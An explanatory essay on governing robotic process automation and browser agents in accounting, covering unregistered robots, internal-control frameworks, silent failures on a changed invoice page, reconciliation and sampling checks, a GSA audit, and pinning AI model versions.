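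## Keeping track of many robots as software changes

Some companies no longer know how many robots they have, and staff can't check the logs of robots they don't know about. In *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)* (2024), Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues studied this and other problems that robots cause in accounting. According to Accounting Today, they interviewed 26 people involved with RPA at one Fortune 500 company. They then asked the company's external auditors, 16 chief audit executives and 22 specialists in IT auditing to review the results.

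They report five findings:

- Companies use robots as a quick fix for a bad system and then keep the bad system. One leader compared RPA to a drug that relieves the pain but doesn't treat the cause.
- Robots weaken security and internal controls. Some run without the IT department's knowledge, and some hold passwords that make them a target for hackers.
- Robots cost more than companies expect, because somebody has to monitor, test and secure them.
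- Companies struggle to decide how much freedom departments should have to build their own.
- Staff forget how to do the work that robots have taken over.

The interviews come from a single company, and the outside reviewers gave their opinions on the findings, so the study is good evidence that these things happen but can't show how often.

### Robots nobody registered

One leader told the researchers that he knew of 185 robots in his organization, but that there could be more. Others described "dark spots" in the company, where people ran robots they hadn't registered with the IT department. The external auditor had found robots that mattered to the audit but were unknown to the financial reporting team.

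Waddoups, one of the researchers, says in an interview with Hurst (2023) in *Q&A* that a company they spoke to got into trouble with its external auditors because it did not know how many robots it had. He blames the fact that employees can build robots without knowing how to code, which is also what makes robots attractive.

Suppose a purchasing analyst spends an afternoon recording a robot that copies exchange rates into a spreadsheet every morning. The robot runs on her own computer under her own login, so she has no reason to involve IT. A colleague in finance then starts using the spreadsheet for the quarterly accounts. A robot that nobody has tested now affects the company's published figures, although neither employee did anything that looked risky.

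The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide for US government agencies, calls such people "rogue automation builders". It recommends a central team that controls who can build and deploy robots. But a slow central team gives people a reason to go around it. Some interviewees at the Fortune 500 company wanted every robot to go through a complete development process, while others wanted leaner rules and more autonomy.

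### The fourteen controls

Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024) also worked with a Fortune 500 company on a set of rules for managing robots. *Development of a Framework of Key Internal Control and Governance Principles* describes 14 requirements in four areas, which the researchers presented to 84 professionals at different organizations for comment.

COSO, a joint body of five American accounting and auditing associations, publishes a general framework for internal control that many companies and auditors use. It also commissioned and published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), a guide that fits the 14 requirements into that framework.

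| Area | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use a robot | Check whether existing software could do the job. Check whether an existing robot could. Hold robots to existing IT rules. Make sure developers are competent and follow policy. Identify the robots that affect internal controls. |
| Access and authorization | Let people see a robot's code only if their job requires it. Apply password and cybersecurity policies. |
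| Managing changes | Keep an accurate inventory of all unattended robots. Have a formal procedure for changing robots. Restrict who can put a changed robot into live use. |
| IT operations | Set up and monitor the robots' servers to a defined standard. Have a procedure for incidents. Monitor and log departures from the schedule. Write and apply backup and recovery policies. |

The first two requirements address the quick-fix problem, since a company that has to look for a better tool may find that it doesn't need a new robot. The rules on changes apply separation of duties to the robots. A developer who wants to change a robot submits a request, someone else approves it, and the person who wrote the new version can't put it into live use. Otherwise a developer could add a friend's bank account to the payment robot without anyone else reviewing the change.

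The inventory should record each robot's purpose, location, version and the people responsible for it, and the company should regularly compare the list with the robots that are running. I would also record the programs and websites each robot uses, so the company can tell which robots a software update will affect.

The inventory rule covers only unattended robots, though. This makes some sense, because an attended robot has a user who will notice if it crashes, and it can do no more than that user could. But the analyst's exchange-rate robot is attended, and so, probably, are many of the robots that employees build for themselves. Under a strict reading of the rule, the company could keep a perfect inventory and still not know that the analyst's robot exists. It would also not know whom to warn when the exchange-rate website changed, or that nobody was maintaining the robot after the analyst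 left.

The guide isn't consistent. A checklist in its appendix calls for an up-to-date inventory of all robots, "including unattended bots", which is the better rule. But registering an attended robot that only fills in its owner's timesheet may not be worth the effort. A reasonable cut-off would be to register attended robots only when someone else relies on the result.

### When the robot carries on

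When a robot crashes, people at least know that something is wrong. In a silent failure, a screen or process changes, the robot keeps running, and people accept its wrong data as correct. Suppose an unattended robot collects about 40 invoices a night from a wholesaler's website and enters them in the accounting system. A typical invoice is for $1,200, including $200 in tax.

1. The wholesaler updates its site. The column headed "Total" now shows the amount before tax, and a new column next to it is headed "Total incl. tax".
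2. The robot's selector looks for a column headed "Total" and finds one.
3. The robot reads $1,000. The accounting system accepts this, because it is a perfectly ordinary amount for an invoice.
4. The script reaches its last step and logs the transaction as successful.
5. The same thing happens with the other 39 invoices, and again the next night.
6. After 20 nights, the wholesaler complains that it is owed $160,000.

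If the wholesaler had renamed the column "Amount due" instead, the selector would have found nothing. The robot would have stopped on the first night, and somebody would have repaired it in the morning.

The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break* notes that even a well-designed robot can stop when, for example, a field label changes. It also relays advice to have the robot search for a field's description instead of relying on the exact screen layout. This prevents crashes when a field moves, but the more loosely a robot searches, the more likely it is to find the wrong thing and continue, as CoScripter did when it clicked a random link.

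A change in the process may not appear on the screen. If the finance department decides that packaging should come out of a different budget, a clerk would read the email about the new rule, but the robot will go on charging the old budget if nobody tells the developer.

Three kinds of check can catch these errors. Reconciling means comparing the total the robot entered with a total from somewhere else, such as the wholesaler's own statement. Sampling means having a person compare some finished items with their sources. An alert on run times tells somebody when a run takes unusually long or finishes unusually fast. Each misses something:

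| What changed | Reconciling with the wholesaler's statement | Sampling the entered invoices | Alert on run times |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Total" no longer includes tax | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
| The site shows only 10 invoices per page, and the robot reads just the first page | Catches it | Misses it, because the 10 it entered are correct | Catches it, if the alert covers short runs |
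| Packaging belongs to a different budget | Misses it, because the sum is the same | Catches it, if the checker knows the new rule | Misses it |

The reconciliation works only if the second total comes from an independent source. If the developer has the robot add up the "Total" column and compare the sum with what it entered, the two will match to the cent. On a forum for Blue Prism, another RPA product, MikeWright2 describes in *Reconciliation of data entered* being asked how his team checked the prices its robots had typed in. He answered that robots could check themselves but would only be "marking their own homework". He also said that they always entered data with complete accuracy. That may well be true of the typing, but the wholesaler's robot also types exactly what it reads, so accurate typing doesn't show that it read the right figures.

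Alexiou objects that checking a robot thoroughly means redoing its work, which cancels the benefit. This is true if the person checks everything, but checking a sample takes much less work. If a script makes the same mistake on every invoice, checking one is enough to reveal it. If the error affects only 2 percent of invoices, a sample of 20 would miss it two times out of three, and it would take a sample of about 150 to have a 95 percent chance of including a bad invoice.

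In the COSO guide, Eulerich and colleagues give the example of an alert when a robot exceeds its allotted time by a set percentage. The alert should also catch runs that are too short, since the robot that reads only one page finishes in a quarter of its usual time. The federal guide suggests writing down how many items each run should produce. A count of 10 invoices when about 40 were expected is a clearer warning than a short run time, and a program can check the count every night.

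Learning about the change beforehand is better still. The Federal RPA Community of Practice advises robot teams to ask each system's owners when they plan to change it, and to put the arrangement in writing if necessary. The team can then adapt the robot on a test system, have the person who used to do the task confirm the results, and release the new version on the same day as the update. This should work well for a company's own accounting system, but a wholesaler is unlikely to warn every customer that uses a robot on its website.

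### Rules that nobody follows

Companies and agencies also have to carry out the checks they adopt. GSA's policy once required three checks meant to catch misbehaving robots. The agency was to set up baseline monitoring, which would raise an alert if a robot read, wrote or moved more data than it should. Custodians were to review their robots' logs every week, and the program was to review every robot once a year.

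The GSA Office of Inspector General found that GSA had met none of these three requirements. GSA never developed the monitoring, and the custodians couldn't review the logs because GSA hadn't given them access. Staff told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 GSA published a revised policy that omitted these three.

The staff may have had a point about the weekly reviews. Somebody who read the wholesaler robot's log every Friday would have found nothing but 40 successful transactions a night. But the monitoring could have caught a robot overwriting thousands of records, the kind of accident that worried the auditors. The GSA Office of Inspector General's public listing of the audit shows four of its seven recommendations still open, including the one to reassess the monitoring controls.

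The time spent on such checks should also be subtracted from the time a robot saves. If a robot saves a clerk 20 hours a month, but the clerk's colleagues spend 8 hours reconciling, sampling and repairing, the net saving is 12 hours. GSA had claimed that its robots freed more than 240,000 working hours a year. Auditors from the GSA Office of Inspector General called this figure inaccurate and unreliable, because GSA hadn't asked the robots' users how much time they had saved and hadn't tracked what the robots cost. The office's later *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action on this.

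### Losing the knowledge to check

Somebody has to know what a correct result looks like. MikeWright2 replied that the business department still owned the process, and most RPA teams would probably say the same. But people there may not have priced an order themselves in three years.

The interviewees at the Fortune 500 company worried that employees forget a task once they stop doing it, and that the people who built the robots leave, often without documenting them. If both happen, a company can depend on a process that nobody there understands.

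Column 2's *BPM2023 Day 2* (2023) reports on a conference talk by Moe Wynn about the same problem. When a robot stops working, the organization may find that nobody remembers the process well enough to do it by hand. The federal guide calls this "an exciting problem to have" because it means the robot has saved a lot of work, but it advises agencies to document the process before automating it, keep the documents in one place, and periodically review who the expert is.

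*Is RPA-Related Process Knowledge Loss Real?*, a 2024 case study of an apparel manufacturer, distinguishes intentional from unintentional loss of process knowledge. A company can reasonably let its clerks forget which menu the invoice form is under, but they still need to know that the wholesaler's prices include tax to spot the error.

Forgetting the task does the most damage when a robot fails silently. Someone who has forgotten it can still tell that a crashed robot needs fixing, but only someone who knows roughly what these invoices come to will suspect a mistake when a robot enters $1,000 instead of $1,200. The budget error in the table is even harder to catch, because the checker has to know a rule that took effect after the robot took over the work.

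This evidence comes mostly from interviews, so it doesn't measure how fast people forget or how many more errors they miss as a result. It fits what happened at KAS Bank, where staff who corrected the robots' failed cases could no longer see where the data came from.

One remedy is to have somebody process 20 invoices a month by hand, without seeing the robot's entries, and then compare the two sets. At five minutes each, this takes under two hours. It keeps one person in practice and provides the monthly sample. The company would still depend on the robot, though. If the robot handles 2,000 invoices a month, doing them all by hand would take 167 hours, roughly one person's full-time work. A plan for a long breakdown therefore has to specify which invoices can wait.

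### Agents that adapt to a new screen

If the wholesaler renamed its "Total" column "Amount due", a browser agent would very likely still get the amount right, so nobody would have to repair a script. AWS markets Nova Act for sites where frequent changes break traditional automation.

But each crash was also a warning that the site had changed. Suppose the wholesaler removes the purchase order number from its invoices. A script that needs the number will crash. An agent may notice a "customer reference" of about the same length and enter that instead. The substitute may be right, or it may match 40 invoices with the wrong orders, and the run ends normally either way.

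The agent might handle the new tax column better than the script, because it can read both headings and may realise that the company pays the amount with tax. But it might do so on some nights and not on others. The script's error was fairly easy to deal with because it was the same every time. One invoice was enough to reveal it, and the date of the website's update showed which payments to correct. If the agent gets 2 percent of invoices wrong for varying reasons, the company needs the sample of 150, and once it finds a bad invoice it still doesn't know which others are affected.

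Run-time alerts are also less useful for agents, because an agent's steps vary between runs, so more runs will look unusual when nothing is wrong. Reconciling works just as well for an agent as for a script, because it doesn't depend on how the program reached its result. A company moving from robots to agents should probably do more reconciling.

Agents can also worsen the loss of knowledge. A script at least describes the task in writing, so a new employee can read in it that packaging goes to budget 4410. An agent's instructions may just be "enter the wholesaler's new invoices", and the model works out the rest. This is convenient, but once the clerk who knew the rules has retired, it may be hard to check whether the agent has been following them.

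An inventory of agents is also harder to define. An employee may use one agent in her own browser for fifty different tasks, so a list of agents would give little information about what they do. It makes more sense to register recurring tasks whose results other people use, such as entering a wholesaler's invoices, and to leave out one-off tasks such as searching for a hotel. For each registered task, the company would want to know the owner, the login, the sites involved, the instructions and the model version.

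### When the model changes

The model version belongs on that list because a new one can change an agent's behavior even if the website, instructions and task stay the same. For example, the old model might leave the "discount" field empty, while the new one fills it in from the small print at the bottom of the invoice. To change a scripted robot, somebody in the company has to alter its script, and that person's request starts the change procedure. When the supplier changes an agent's model, nobody in the company has a request to submit.

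Nova Act developers can put off model changes by pinning a fixed version instead of using the "nova-act-latest" label. The sample code in AWS's user guide uses the label, so a developer who copies it will follow the latest version without having decided to. When AWS launched the service in December 2025, the label and the pinned version both led to the same model, so the developer's tests would not have shown which one the code used.

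The label refers to the latest generally released model that the installed version of AWS's development kit supports. An agent's behavior could therefore change because AWS released a model, or because a technician updated the kit during routine maintenance. Nobody can pin AWS's preview models, which alone is a good reason not to use them for payments.

| | Pinned version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
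| Results of earlier tests | Still apply, as long as the websites stay the same | May stop applying at any update |
| Improvements and fixes | Arrive when the company chooses to move | Arrive by themselves |
| Timing of a change | The company's choice, until support ends | The supplier's choice |
| Effect on a company with many agents | It can move them one at a time | They may all change together |

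The last row is easy to overlook. A faulty change to a script affects one robot, but if thirty agents follow the same label, a change in the model can affect all thirty at once. People investigating odd results in purchasing, payroll and travel may not realise for some time that they are looking at the same problem.

Even with pinning, an agent's steps vary from run to run, and the websites continue to change. Pinning also postpones fixes that the company may want, such as better resistance to prompt injection. Still, for work like entering invoices, pinning seems the better choice because it lets the company test and schedule model updates like any other change.

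The test could use past invoices with known answers. A company might have the old and new models each enter the same 50 invoices as drafts in a copy of the accounting system, then compare the results field by field. A new behavior like the one with the discount field would show up at once if it occurred on most invoices.

Processing 50 invoices without a mistake would not prove the new model reliable, because its true error rate could still be almost 6 percent. At that rate, it would make over 100 wrong entries in a month of 2,000 invoices. The company should therefore switch its agents over gradually, starting with those that only read or prepare drafts, and check a larger sample of their work for the first few weeks after each switch.

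AWS released version 1.0 on 2 December 2025. If its guaranteed year of support runs from that date, companies that pinned this version can count on it only until the beginning of December 2026. Testing has to start well before then, or they will have to change models in a hurry.
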